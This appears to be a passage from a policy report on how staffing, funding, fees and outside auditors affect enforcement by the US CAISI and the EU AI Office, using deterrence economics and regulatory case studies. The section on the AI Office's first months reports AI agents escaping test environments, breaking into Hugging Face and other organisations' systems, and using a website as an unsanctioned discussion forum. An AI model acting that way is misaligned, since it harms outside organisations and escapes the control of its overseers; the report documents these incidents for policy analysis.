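Congress is also considering how much CAISI should get long term. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, the figure in the draft Great American AI Act, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. At a hearing in July he said the right amount would probably be close to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

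These bills would authorise spending on CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget laws. A law could therefore give CAISI duties that cost $100 million while the budget continued to provide only $10 million.

### What would $84 million buy?

The Institute for Progress started from the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI, and estimated how many people each would take. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs:

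$195,200 × 1.8 ≈ $350,000 for each employee

Dividing its budget for each kind of work by $350,000 gives a rough idea of the staff involved:

| Work | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
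| Total | $52 million | About 150 |

The institute then allows for one support worker for every six to ten specialists, 10% for overhead, and a further 18% for outside contracts and computing power. Applying those ratios to $52 million gives $74 million to $79 million, fairly close to the institute's upper estimate of $84 million.

Its cheaper version of CAISI would cost $26 million, enough for perhaps 45 specialists at the same ratios. They could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little time to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. The administration has requested about this amount for 2027.

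These figures come from an advocate. The Institute for Progress signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking Congress for more AI funding at the standards agency. SIIA, a software association, also signed, though it had complained about the burden of Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal. The agency's testing body cannot give companies orders, so they can easily support it.

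The institute calls $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter. The comparison shows that the government can afford the budget but doesn't measure the benefits. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, a yearly budget of $84 million would break even by preventing six or seven deaths a year on average, or by cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by about 1 in 155,000. That may well be achievable if officials act on CAISI's results.

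The institute also points out that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because the number of testers a country needs does not grow in proportion to its budget. The same few companies make the strongest models whichever country tests them.

Some of the institute's assumptions probably lead it to underestimate costs. It expects CAISI's tests to last for many years before they need major updates, but models often become too capable for a test within a year or two. It also budgets roughly $5 million for computing power, or 8% of staff and overhead costs, which may not be enough if CAISI has to run large teams of AI agents for days to find out what they can do.

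More importantly, the estimate covers the Action Plan's tasks, which don't include enforcing rules. A regulator would need investigators and lawyers but could do without the hackathons and much of the work on international standards, so its full cost might be higher or lower than $84 million.

The implied staff of about 150 specialists is close to both the 160 that campaigners want in Brussels and the 150 that Voss reported at the UK institute in 2024. The British number may have influenced the other two, because the Institute for Progress compared its numbers with the UK's staffing, and Voss used the UK as his example of what the EU lacked. Britain chose that number for a body that doesn't enforce any rules.

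### Pay, hiring and access

A regulator with enough money may still struggle to hire. Transformer reported that AI Office salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, well below the $195,200 that the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI. Differences in taxes and benefits explain some of the gap, but leading AI companies pay far more than either body. The institute expects CAISI to need special hiring powers to pay senior researchers above the federal limit.

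The EU cannot easily offer higher pay because its salaries follow fixed scales, which Dagens PS identifies as a major reason for slow hiring. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission also needs to offer secure contracts. By contrast, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays would bring in people with current skills, but CAISI would keep losing experienced staff, and some staff would be testing the models of companies they hoped to work for next.

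The UK institute shows that a government can hire quickly. Less than three months after it started, its staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had not appointed a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The UK institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. At least two AI Office employees moved to the UK institute in 2025.

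The European unit did not get a permanent head until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. Until then, the head of the whole AI Office ran the unit. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's AI safety work, came from Google. An experienced official who knows how to get a decision through the Commission may be more useful as head than another researcher, as long as the unit has enough researchers.

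In the United States, staff who do classified testing also need security clearances, which can take months and generally go only to citizens. That rules out many AI researchers, and new CAISI employees may have to wait before doing the work they were hired for.

Staff also need access to the models, which a regulator cannot get just by hiring more people. The AI Office can demand access, while CAISI depends on agreements with developers. Other parts of government may have neither that power nor such agreements. The Institute for Progress reports that CISA, which protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks, still could not use Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although the model's main danger was its ability to carry out such attacks.

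### The halt on publishing

A president can also limit what a testing body achieves without changing its budget. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. A week earlier, Trump's executive order had assigned the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

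Some results are worth keeping secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help criminals do the same. But CAISI had also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, in which it warned American businesses about security weaknesses. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and work alongside the National Security Agency.

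If CAISI cannot publish, extra staff will still help officials who receive its results, but will help everyone else much less. Companies choosing a model, state attorneys general investigating one, and federal agencies preparing impact analyses would have to rely more on what developers say. The administration asked for CAISI's budget to more than double in the same year, so the reported halt was not a plan to shut it down. The reported halt shows that CAISI's output depends on the White House as well as on its funding.

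### Could a small expert body be enough?

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to supervise than most regulated industries. A food safety agency has to inspect thousands of sites, while only a handful of companies develop the strongest AI models. Touzet, calling for active enforcement, argues that the AI Office should concentrate on those companies. She wasn't defending the current staffing, but her advice is also the best argument for a small regulator, because a few dozen good people can get to know a few companies very well.

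EU law also helps by letting the office bring in outside experts for an evaluation, and developers that have signed the Code of Practice can expect fewer demands for information. Starting an investigation doesn't take a large staff either. The office sent its first formal information requests on August 29, less than a month after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

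How many staff a regulator needs depends on how thoroughly it has to check each model. If eight developers each release three important models a year, the regulator has 24 to check. If two people spend a month checking the documents for each model, it needs only four people. If five people spend two months testing each one, it needs 20, and a unit of 36 could just about cope. If ten people spend three months on each, it needs 60, not counting staff for incident investigations and legal work. These numbers are invented, but they show why sensible people can disagree so widely about staffing. A regulator needs about four people for these checks if the rule requires developers to publish a safety framework, but 20 to 60 if the rule depends on independent tests.

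The calculation also assumes that releases are spread evenly over the year. But competitors often launch within weeks of each other, and a regulator with only enough staff for an average month would fall behind in busy ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Under that plan, if CAISI had too few staff, some models would reach the public without a completed test.

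Outside experts can help regulators during busy periods, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of the qualified evaluators also work for the developers.

The EU has also made it harder for its office to stay small and specialised. The unit for frontier models has a narrow job, but the office around it handles copyright, transparency, online platforms and support for European AI companies. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not devote all its enforcement resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, because the law covers other risks too. Moving staff to those risks would leave fewer people to oversee the most dangerous models. Three dozen experts might be enough to monitor a handful of companies for a few catastrophic risks, but only if the Commission gives them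 little else to do.

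## How does a shortage of staff change what a rule achieves?

A shortage of staff makes a regulator less likely to catch and fine a company that breaks a rule. This matters much more for an expensive duty, such as holding back a model, than for a cheap one, such as filing a report, where even a small chance of a large fine makes compliance the better choice. The EU's AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them, but by early December 2026 it had fined nobody. Its most important cases depend on an unclear exemption in the law and on Europe's willingness to confront American companies at least as much as on the size of its staff.

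### When does it pay to break a rule?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of the model, a firm that cares only about money complies when the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) exceeds the cost of complying.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The EU can fine it up to 3% of that, or €600 million. If complying costs €30 million, the chance of a full fine must exceed 30 ÷ 600, or 5%, for the expected fine to outweigh the cost of complying. Regulators often fine much less than the maximum, and a fine of €60 million would raise the required chance to 50%.

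| Cost of complying | Required chance of a €600 million fine | Required chance of a €60 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| €1.4 million | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| €30 million | 5% | 50% |
| €300 million | 50% | No chance is high enough |

The first row uses The Future Society's estimate for testing and documenting one very large model. A tiny agency could probably enforce that duty, as long as companies believed it would impose large fines. The last row might describe a rule that delays an important release by several weeks. **Staffing therefore matters most for the duties that cost developers most.**

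Becker pointed out that a government can spend less on enforcement by raising fines, because catching offenders takes staff, while a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. The EU's cap on fines limits how far a regulator can do this. If the chance of a fine were only 1%, deterring the developer from saving €30 million by breaking the rule would take a fine of more than €3 billion, or 15% of its turnover.

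Slow cases also weaken deterrence. Suppose a firm pays a €600 million fine five years after making the saving, and discounts future money at 10% a year. When it makes the saving, the fine is worth only about €373 million to the firm, so the chance of a fine needed to deter it rises from 5% to 8%.

A shortage of staff can also reduce the chance of a fine at more than one step. Suppose an agency has a 40% chance of noticing a violation, a 50% chance of then completing a case, and a 60% chance of winning in court. The overall chance of a fine is 12%, which is enough to deter the developer in the example. If a smaller staff halves the first two chances, the overall chance falls to 3%, and the developer can expect to profit from breaking the rule.

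Real companies have other reasons to comply. A scandal can drive away customers and employees, and the AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it €2 billion in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. Victims may also be able to sue, although the EU has shelved its plans for AI liability rules, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

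These omissions may explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small, a puzzle the economist Winston Harrington described in 1988. He showed that a regulator can get this result by watching past offenders more closely, so that a first violation costs a firm more than the fine, but closer watching also takes staff.

### What low compliance does to the benefits

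An impact analysis often assumes that every firm complies. The following figures are invented, although the two agency budgets resemble the proposed and actual budgets of CAISI. Suppose a rule would bring benefits of $400 million a year and compliance costs of $150 million if everyone obeyed it. If a share c of firms complies and the agency costs A million dollars, then:

Net benefit = c × 250 − A

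| | Larger agency | Smaller agency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms complying | 90% | 30% |
| Benefits minus compliance costs | $225 million | $75 million |
| Cost of the agency | $84 million | $15 million |
| Net benefit | $141 million | $60 million |

If the agency were the smaller one, an analyst who assumed full compliance would estimate a net benefit of $235 million, almost four times the true figure. The rule would still be worth having, but giving the agency another $69 million would more than double the rule's net benefit.

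On these figures, extra staff are worth their cost only if each additional $1 million raises compliance by at least 0.4 percentage points. If the larger budget raised compliance only from 30% to 50%, the net benefit would fall to $41 million.

The formula also assumes that all firms are equally dangerous, which can overstate the net benefit of a badly enforced rule. Suppose the rule covers ten firms, each of which would pay $15 million to comply, and the three riskiest account for $280 million of the $400 million in benefits. If those three evade the rule and the other seven obey it, the benefits are $120 million and the compliance costs are $105 million. The smaller agency costs the remaining $15 million, so the net benefit is zero. With 70% of firms complying, the formula would have given a net benefit of $160 million.

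The riskiest firms have some reason to evade a rule, because a company with poor security has the most work to do and the most to hide. In frontier AI, however, journalists, customers and regulators watch the developers of the strongest models most closely, so a rule's benefits might fall more slowly than compliance does.

### How an overstretched regulator works

An agency that cannot look for violations itself has to wait for someone to report them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses also have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken the Act, and Mondaq expects a well-supported complaint to serve as the factual basis for an inquiry. Outsiders can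 report violations they can see, such as missing documentation, but only an employee is likely to know that a company skipped a safety test.

A shortage of staff also makes easy cases more attractive, such as checking whether a developer has published a summary of its training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the AI Office's first round of requests put questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies and questions on safety to about ten. The office was not necessarily avoiding hard cases, since far fewer companies have the most advanced models. Still, the incentive to choose easy cases is a reason not to judge a regulator by how many cases it opens.

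Agencies short of staff may also settle cases that deserve a decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies under EU privacy law because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2023 that the commission had closed 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution". A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but it does little to deter the company from treating everyone else the same way.

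A provider can also retire an AI model before a slow case about it ends. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that providers can tell regulators they have shut down the model in question and now use a different one.

If a rule lets developers release a model when the regulator misses its evaluation deadline, a shortage of staff can lead to the release of untested models. OpenAI proposed such a rule for CAISI as a federal law in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of the plan, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release even if it finished in time, and that the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI could finish four evaluations a month and developers submitted six models, two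 would reach the public untested, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could aim for a busy month.

OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI and proposes delaying the requirement until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. But a regulator that has enough staff when a law takes effect may not two years later. Khan suggests either tying funding to the number of evaluations or giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would help with a busy month but not with a permanent shortage, because two more models would join the queue every month.

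Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a different one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. If such a plan also made developers wait for the result, a shortage of staff would delay models instead of leading to their release untested. Users would get the benefits of those models later, but developers would have a strong interest in a well-funded regulator, because a shortage would hurt them in a way it does not under OpenAI's plan.

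### What happened when other regulators did more

Workplace safety offers some of the best evidence that inspections matter, because California chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The inspected firms were no more likely to cut jobs or go out of business. An agency that can afford fewer inspections will therefore probably prevent fewer injuries.

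More inspections do not always help this much. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to more than double inspections at randomly chosen factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Inspectors found more violations, but compliance improved only slightly, and the factories did not face heavy penalties any more often. The regulator already used its own judgement to visit the worst polluters. Duflo and her colleagues estimated that inspections chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

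The Gujarat result supports SaferAI campaigner Chloé Touzet's advice to concentrate the AI Office's staff on the few most capable developers. It also fits Becker's model, since catching more violators does little if nobody punishes them. But the regulator in Gujarat could choose its targets well because it had local knowledge, and an AI regulator without access to models may not know which ones to worry about.

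Publicity can help a small staff achieve more. Matthew Johnson found in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that when the US workplace safety agency issued a press release about one employer's violations, other employers nearby improved. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that one additional water pollution fine cut violations among American pulp and paper mills in the same state by about two-thirds over the following year, mostly at mills that had not been fined.

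The effect could be even stronger in frontier AI, where every developer would hear about a large fine the same day. But safety and environmental inspectors could count injuries and measure pollution to see whether firms had improved. An AI developer might respond to a fine by writing longer reports, and a regulator without technical staff would struggle to distinguish this from safer behaviour.

### The AI Office's first four months

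The AI Office's first important cases began before it had the power to fine anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then revealed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had misconfigured the test environment and given Claude real internet access. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

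Mätzler writes that the office's powers began on August 2 and that it sent its first information requests on August 24. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on August 26. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, whether they allow outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The office also sent companies instructions on how an outside evaluation should work. A developer that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

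The office's dependence on companies' own reports became obvious in September, when independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI had also not reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

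More staff at the AI Office might not have found either incident, because the evidence was on other organisations' systems and in OpenAI's own records. The Act's wording is also a problem, because it requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves it unclear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

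OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents about the summer's attacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on November 24.

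On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still saying only that it was assessing the replies. Proceedings would therefore begin about five months after the companies disclosed the attacks. This is quick for a European regulator, but the office may end up investigating models that their developers have already replaced.

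### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, according to MLex (2026), and OpenAI had meant to test them in isolation. The Act does not clearly settle whether the exemption still applies when a test meant to be isolated accidentally affects real systems.

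The Commission has given several reasons why the law applies. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risks run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

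Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, so the exemption covers only the work before that point. Under this reading, the Act would cover a system that a company's own engineers use every day. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a cybersecurity test, which is close to what the exemption describes.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Sergey Lagodinsky, another member who worked on the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty"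 and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, replies that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world. He is surely right as a matter of policy, but a court has to apply the text, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros will argue for the broadest exemption it can.

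Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That case would still depend on whether the duty to assess risks applied at the time. A narrower case might avoid this dispute. If a developer later releases a model that escaped during testing, the office could ask whether the risk assessment for the release took the escape into account, without having to show that the Act covered the test.

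### Is the problem staff, law or political will?

Becker's model helps separate these limits because each affects a different part of the chance of a fine. In the earlier example, an agency noticed 40% of violations, completed cases against half of those, and won 60% of those cases, for an overall chance of 12%. If an unclear exemption reduces its chance of winning in court to 20%, the overall chance falls to 4%, too low to deter the developer. To raise it back above 5% without changing the law, the agency would have to notice more than half of all violations or complete many more cases, and making the law clearer would probably be cheaper.

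The AI Office did not need many people to notice the summer's main incidents, because the companies reported them, and it questioned more than 30 companies in its first month. A shortage of staff is more likely to matter once formal proceedings begin, when someone has to check the companies' answers and perhaps repeat their tests. Benifei and Pandit both want the office to have more people and expertise.

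According to both Mondaq and Soares, the office can restrict a model's availability, and Soares adds that it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, was therefore mistaken when he told MLex that the office cannot restrict models in the European market and that fines are its strongest tool. He is more convincing when he warns that a restriction may achieve little if people can still find the model on the internet.

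Regulators also need access to models, which hiring more staff cannot secure. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. Donald Trump had already warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Soares reported in July. But that fine shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to accept conflict with the United States.

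Ireland's enforcement of privacy law shows how to tell a lack of will from a lack of staff. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2021 that 98% of major cross-border cases referred to the Irish regulator were still unresolved, a figure the regulator disputed. A shortage of investigators could explain such a backlog, but not why the regulator proposed fining WhatsApp only €30 million to €50 million in December 2020. After other European regulators objected, it imposed €225 million in 2021. In 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, and the following year its European counterparts made it impose €1.2 billion.

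The same kind of comparison will be possible for the AI Office. If it is short of staff, all its cases should move slowly, including those against European companies. If it lacks political will, it should be slowest or most lenient with American companies. If the research exemption is the problem, cases about released models should progress while those about models still in testing stall. The record so far fits the last pattern best, because the office sent its general questions quickly and has been much slower with the test incidents. But four months and two main cases are limited evidence, and both companies are American.

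### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

In the cases discussed so far, a badly enforced rule could at worst waste money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a weak rule could reduce safety.

The economic model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some level. A second company then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each pays for its own safety work. That cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

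In one simple version, each unit of safety in the final product adds one unit of revenue, and the two companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each improves safety by 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.38, which is below what the product already reaches, and applies the rule only to the second company. The developer knows that the second company must reach 0.38 whatever happens, so it can stop spending on safety. The second company then does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38, the developer's profit rises slightly, and the second company's profit falls by about three-quarters.

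A stricter rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than without regulation. Each company would have done more for safety if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the rule provides that assurance.

Laufer and colleagues assume that strict penalties make everyone comply, so their result is about weak standards, not weak enforcement. It is also purely theoretical. In reality, a developer that neglected safety might lose customers to a competitor or face a scandal of its own, and the simple version of the model includes neither possibility.

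Uneven enforcement could still produce a similar situation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains that the AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models in the EU, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. If the national authorities enforced their rules strictly and the AI Office could not do the same, developers might leave safety to the businesses that use their models. This is unlikely soon because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. It would become more likely if those rules took effect while the AI Office was still short of staff.

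## Can fees, outside auditors or AI tools make up for a shortage of staff?

Fees can pay for more staff, and outside auditors can do much of the checking, but the agency still needs experts of its own. Fees mostly move costs from taxpayers to developers, and paid audits may raise the total cost. AI tools could lower it, though there is little evidence so far that they improve an agency's decisions.

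| Remedy | Who pays | Likely effect on total cost | What the agency must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Developers | Little change | Recruit and keep the experts |
| Outside auditors | Developers | Probably higher | Judge audits and repeat some tests |
| AI for compliance work | Developers | Lower | Check that the tools work |
| AI for drafting rules | Taxpayers | Lower, if the rules survive in court | Recognise mistakes in a draft |

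### Charging the companies

The EU already charges the largest online platforms fees under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The European Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. The fees came to about €45 million in the first year and €58 million in the second. By early 2025 roughly 130 people were enforcing the law, and the Commission planned to have 200 by the end of that year. The AI Office's unit for the most capable models, which has no fee income, had 36 people in August 2026.

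Because of the profit cap, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. Meta has complained about this. The same formula would work badly for frontier AI, since OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and would have owed nothing. A fee based on revenue would avoid the problem.

Companies can also fight a fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees of Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court gave the Commission up to a year to fix this. Fee income did not make enforcement fast either. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

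American drug companies have paid fees for much longer. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge these fees, and the FDA promised faster reviews in return. The fee for a new drug application was about $100,000 in the first year and about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Fees now pay for around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the FDA had used the fees to increase its number of reviewers by about 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA had also accepted deadlines, so the extra staff may not be the only reason approvals became faster.

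In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to later need a serious warning or leave the market. The FDA disputed this. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines that came with the fees led reviewers to rush some decisions.

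Drug companies have good reason to accept the fees, because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. A frontier developer that is allowed to release its model before the regulator finishes its review would gain much less from paying them.

The FDA's fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Congress limits the agency's dependence on fees by letting it collect them only if its ordinary funding stays above a minimum. A frontier AI regulator would be more dependent on the companies it regulates, because three or four of them might pay most of its budget. A lawsuit by one of them could leave the regulator unable to pay its staff.

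Large developers could afford the fees. If CAISI had the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends, and charged it all to the developers of 24 important models, the fee would be $3.5 million per model, less than the fee for a drug application. That is 0.7% of the development cost of a $500 million model, but 7% for a $50 million model.

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law charges frontier developers for supervision. New York appears to be the exception. Its Department of Financial Services has long charged banks and insurers for their supervision, and the state's amended frontier law extends such charges to large AI developers. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI's director write rules on fees.

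A fee hardly changes the total cost of a rule, because the same people still have to do the same work. It also does not remove the obstacles to hiring, such as official pay scales and security clearances.

### Auditors that the developer pays

Private auditors can pay market salaries, which may be the best argument for using them. The draft Great American AI Act calls them independent verification organizations. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they would audit each large developer twice a year, and developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would license the auditors but could not veto a model's release.

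The Illinois law has no licensing scheme for auditors, and the developer hires and pays the auditor. Bullock thinks only the risk of being sued after an accident would discourage a company from choosing a lenient one. Under the draft Act, CAISI's rules would have to cover auditors' conflicts of interest and require disclosure of who funds them, and CAISI could revoke auditors' licences.

Another experiment in Gujarat shows how much such rules can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the economists also assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat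 some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

CAISI could adopt all these changes, though the experiment tested them together and cannot show which mattered most. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random would be easy to copy. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a safety test can take weeks and experts often disagree about what its result means. CAISI would also need people who could run the test themselves.

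As an invented example, suppose an audit takes five people two months, and 12 developers each need two audits a year. The audits would take 20 person-years of work annually. At the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for each federal employee, CAISI could do them for $7 million. If private auditors charge twice as much, developers pay $14 million, and CAISI still needs perhaps ten people, costing $3.5 million, to license auditors and repeat some of their tests. **Public spending falls by half, but the total cost rises from $7 million to $17.5 million.** That might still be worthwhile if CAISI could never have hired the 20 people.

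An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Under the draft, CAISI could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for refusing the auditor access to records. Bullock finds it much less clear that the developer would have to fix what the auditor criticised. CAISI might try to fill this gap with a rule, but courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Trahan's office has signalled that it may correct this gap in the draft.

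The draft also protects auditors from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan. This might persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but the main penalty for a careless auditor would then be losing its licence. If only three firms were qualified, CAISI would hesitate to revoke a firm's licence, because the other two could not easily take over its clients.

Some proposals are weaker on this point. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

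### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have promised to hire auditors without a law requiring them to. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026 that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027.

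Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might check compliance with.

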